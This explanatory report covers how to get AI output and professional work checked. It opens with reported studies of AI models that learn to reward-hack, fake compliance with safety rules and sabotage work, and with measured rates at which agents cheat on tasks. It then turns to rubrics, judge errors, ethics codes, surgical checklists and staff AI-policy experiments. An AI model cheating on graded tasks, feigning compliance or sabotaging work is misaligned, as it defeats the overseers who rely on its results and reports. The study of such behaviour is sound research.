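Adding a prohibition to the prompt during training can make a model behave worse if the reward still favours cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to fake compliance with safety rules and sabotage work. Strict warnings against cheating during training increased this other misconduct, while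 explicit permission to cheat greatly reduced it. One explanation is that a model rewarded for doing what its instructions forbid learns to disregard instructions in general.

The damage may be narrower in other cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks it could find. That version cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved about as well as the normal model, unless the researchers made a harmful request look like a graded task.

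### What a deployer can do without training

Most employers, law firms and accounting departments use models they cannot retrain, but they can choose among them. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat when a task gives them the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but a gap between 4% and 60% should influence a purchase. Deployers should still run their own tests on each new model, as with hiring bias.

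The effect of an instruction not to cheat depends on the model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives results for tasks that could not be completed honestly. On coding tasks, the instruction reduced cheating by Claude Mythos Preview from 37.5% to 20.0%, and by Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.0% to 37.5%. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, cheating by Mythos Preview fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but cheating by Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

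A deployer can also use the criteria without training on them. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic advises users of Claude Fable 5 to give it success criteria for checking its own results. Anthropic also warns that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive, so a company should check whether its old instructions still help. If a separate judge checks the results, a rubric should make the judge more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of various sizes to score pairs of answers, one approved by medical practitioners and one deliberately made worse. A rubric helped every judge prefer the approved answer, and helped the smallest judges most.

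The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest how to write such a rubric. A criterion that requires both a cap on liability and an exemption should be split in two, because judges often accept an answer that meets only half of it. The rubric should also include a check for any obligation in the draft that the client did not request.

Another option is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. This carries a milder form of the risk in training, because it too favours drafts that fool the judge. Suppose that none of 16 drafts meets a criterion and that the judge wrongly accepts each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

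1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

That draft will probably win. A person, or at least a different judge, should therefore check the winner against its sources.

Companies that use downloadable models can train them. Gunjal and colleagues did each training run on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which a mid-sized company could rent, although their model was small by current standards. It would be harder to collect enough reference answers and keep some out of training so that experts could test whether training had improved the model's work.

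## Studies of written rules given to professionals

A company that cannot retrain its model can still give its staff a rule, such as "verify before filing". Sullivan & Cromwell gave its lawyers a similar rule and training, but invented citations still reached the court. One failure is weak evidence of how such rules usually work, but researchers have studied written rules for software developers, managers and surgical teams.

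### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

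Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then responded to 11 ethical dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. In one dilemma, they could download data to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. Another, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, involved software that evades a regulator's test.

The researchers randomly assigned 78 participants to see a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text, and told them the code was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

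Both groups heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment tested what the code added to a general reminder. Some dilemmas also left little room for the code to change answers. In one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office. With only 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference on any one dilemma only if it was roughly 27 percentage points or more. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies, in other fields, that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

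The participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. This would be a bigger problem in a study of checking, because it is much easier to say in a survey that one would read all 60 cases cited in a brief than to read them the night before a deadline. A survey would therefore probably make a verification rule look more effective than it is.

A real example may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

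### Making somebody responsible

An employer can also appoint someone to make sure a policy has an effect. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) compared this approach with others at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined employers' annual reports to the government on the race and sex of their staff with a survey of when each workplace adopted any of seven diversity measures.

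Three of the measures assigned responsibility: a committee, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan, which sets yearly goals and usually puts an officer in charge of them. Training and evaluations were meant to change how individual managers behaved. Mentoring and networking programmes were meant to give women and minority employees better contacts. The table shows the average percentage of managers from each group when employers adopted a measure, and the estimated percentage with the measure in place.

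| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0 → 26.2 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7 → 17.1 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2 → 14.2 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7 → 2.1 | No clear change |
| Networking | 19.3 → 20.6 | No clear change | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | 16.0 → 16.8 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.2 |
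| Diversity training | No clear change | 1.7 → 1.6 | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. The gains were small in absolute terms, since a rise from 1.4% to 1.8% means four more Black women among every 1,000 managers. Training had the poorest results, yet by 2002, 39% of workplaces used it and only 19% had a committee.

Training did somewhat better where the employer had also made somebody responsible for diversity. White women's odds of being managers were then about 14% higher than the separate effects of the two measures would predict. Combining evaluations with assigned responsibility had a similar benefit for white women, but neither combination clearly helped Black women or Black men. Kalev and colleagues argue that production and financial targets tend to take priority over a goal that everybody shares but nobody has as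 their main job. Similarly, at Goldberg Segalla, each partner left it to somebody else to read the cases.

Inspection also seemed to matter more than having a rule. Employers that signed a federal contract became subject to affirmative action regulations, but this alone did not increase the diversity of their managers. After a federal compliance review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8% for white women and Black men.

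These data are observational, because employers chose which measures to adopt. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as industry, and they allowed for national trends. However, this method cannot separate a measure's effect from that of another change made at the same time. For example, a new chief executive who wants more women in management might set up a committee and also promote more women directly, and the analysis would attribute both effects to the committee. Employers might also have adopted training mainly to defend against lawsuits but set up committees because they wanted change, in which case part of the difference in results between training and committees would reflect the employers' motives.

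The researchers tested for some of these problems by looking for signs that diversity was already changing two or three years before employers adopted a measure, and by repeating the analysis using only employers that adopted it at some point. The results were much the same. These tests make the causal interpretation more plausible, but only random assignment could rule out the alternatives. The study also measured who became a manager, so it is indirect evidence about whether making someone responsible would get briefs or invoices checked.

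### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

A surgical checklist is closer to a verification rule, because people use it to confirm particular facts before they do something they cannot undo. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and a count of the sponges. The surgical team confirms them aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

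Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared results at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after each adopted one (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

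| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after (operations in Ontario) | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Both | Neither |

Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector. Haynes and colleagues told the local leaders where existing practice fell short, helped to train staff and visited every site. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, but the province did not require formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways.

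Ontario's surgical teams may have used the checklist badly. By their own count, the hospitals used it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures. A nurse can tick a box for a checklist that the team rushed through, just as a manager can sign a reconciliation without reading it.

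Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed it and did not fall among the others. Much of that difference may be because teams skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. In the eight hospitals, Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to only 56.7%.

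Low risk among Ontario's patients cannot explain most of the difference between its results and those of the eight hospitals. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on the eye, so the checklist may have had few deaths to prevent. But the results were similar for patients at higher risk. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital, and from 4.51% to 4.12% in emergency operations. Neither fall was statistically significant, and both were under 10% in relative terms, whereas deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half.

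The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the checklist, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The results from individual hospitals are mixed evidence on this point:

- At one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six safety steps, and that figure did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, but so may something unrelated to the checklist.
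- At another, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Here there is an obvious way for the checklist to have worked.

The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after adoption, and it relied on administrative records that can miss complications. Canadian authors writing for Longwoods objected to its method, including one who had helped hospitals across the country introduce the checklist. The study's main advantage is that it covered nearly every hospital in the province, including those with no special interest in safety research.

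The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They make it very unlikely that requiring the checklist halved deaths, but they don't show that the checklist was useless. Poor use of the checklist and an inflated result in the first study probably both contributed to the gap between the studies. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because Urbach and colleagues had no independent record of what happened in the operating rooms.

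### Experiments with AI policies for staff

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave workers an AI-use policy and measured how carefully they checked AI output. The closest studies measured how workers interpreted a policy or whether they followed another kind of rule.

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, collected real AI policies from people who hire freelancers and showed them to 100 other freelancers. The freelancers planned to follow the policies as they understood them, but they often thought restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the clients intended and permissive policies allowed less. For instance, a freelancer allowed to use AI for "minor tasks" might use it to write to a customer, which clients tended to consider a major task. Many policies used vague phrases such as "using AI with common sense". Freelancers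 who had previously worked under explicit AI policies interpreted new ones more accurately.

An instruction to check AI output can be just as vague. "Verify before filing", for example, leaves open who should check and how much checking is enough. In a survey reported in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 87 workers (8.8%) said that somebody should check AI output but left the same two questions open.

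Even a precise procedure can fail. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers told some pairs to meet online, discuss a plan and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. Of the 165 people in this group whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only 37 followed the procedure as intended. Another 77 could not meet their partner online, and 51 met but did not use Copilot together. The procedure covered how to use AI, not how to check it, but a verification rule could fail for similar practical reasons, such as a lawyer having no access to the database that holds the cases.

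Some people also break a simple ban. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers twice told a control group not to use outside help. They found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the group. Another 7% left the page and had sudden jumps in word count, which is weaker evidence.

In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who earned money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often and were right more often. The payments did not improve accuracy when no AI advice was available, so they seem to have worked by changing how people used the advice. The experiments did not test a written policy, but they suggest that rewarding accuracy or penalizing errors can reduce overreliance on AI.

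A large law or accounting firm could run the missing experiment by giving AI-written drafts with planted errors to two randomly chosen groups of staff, showing only one group the verification policy, and logging which sources each person opened. If 40% of people would open the sources without the policy and 50% with it, the firm would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also count the errors each group catches, because people can look at the evidence and still accept a faulty recommendation, as many reviewers did in the hiring experiment.
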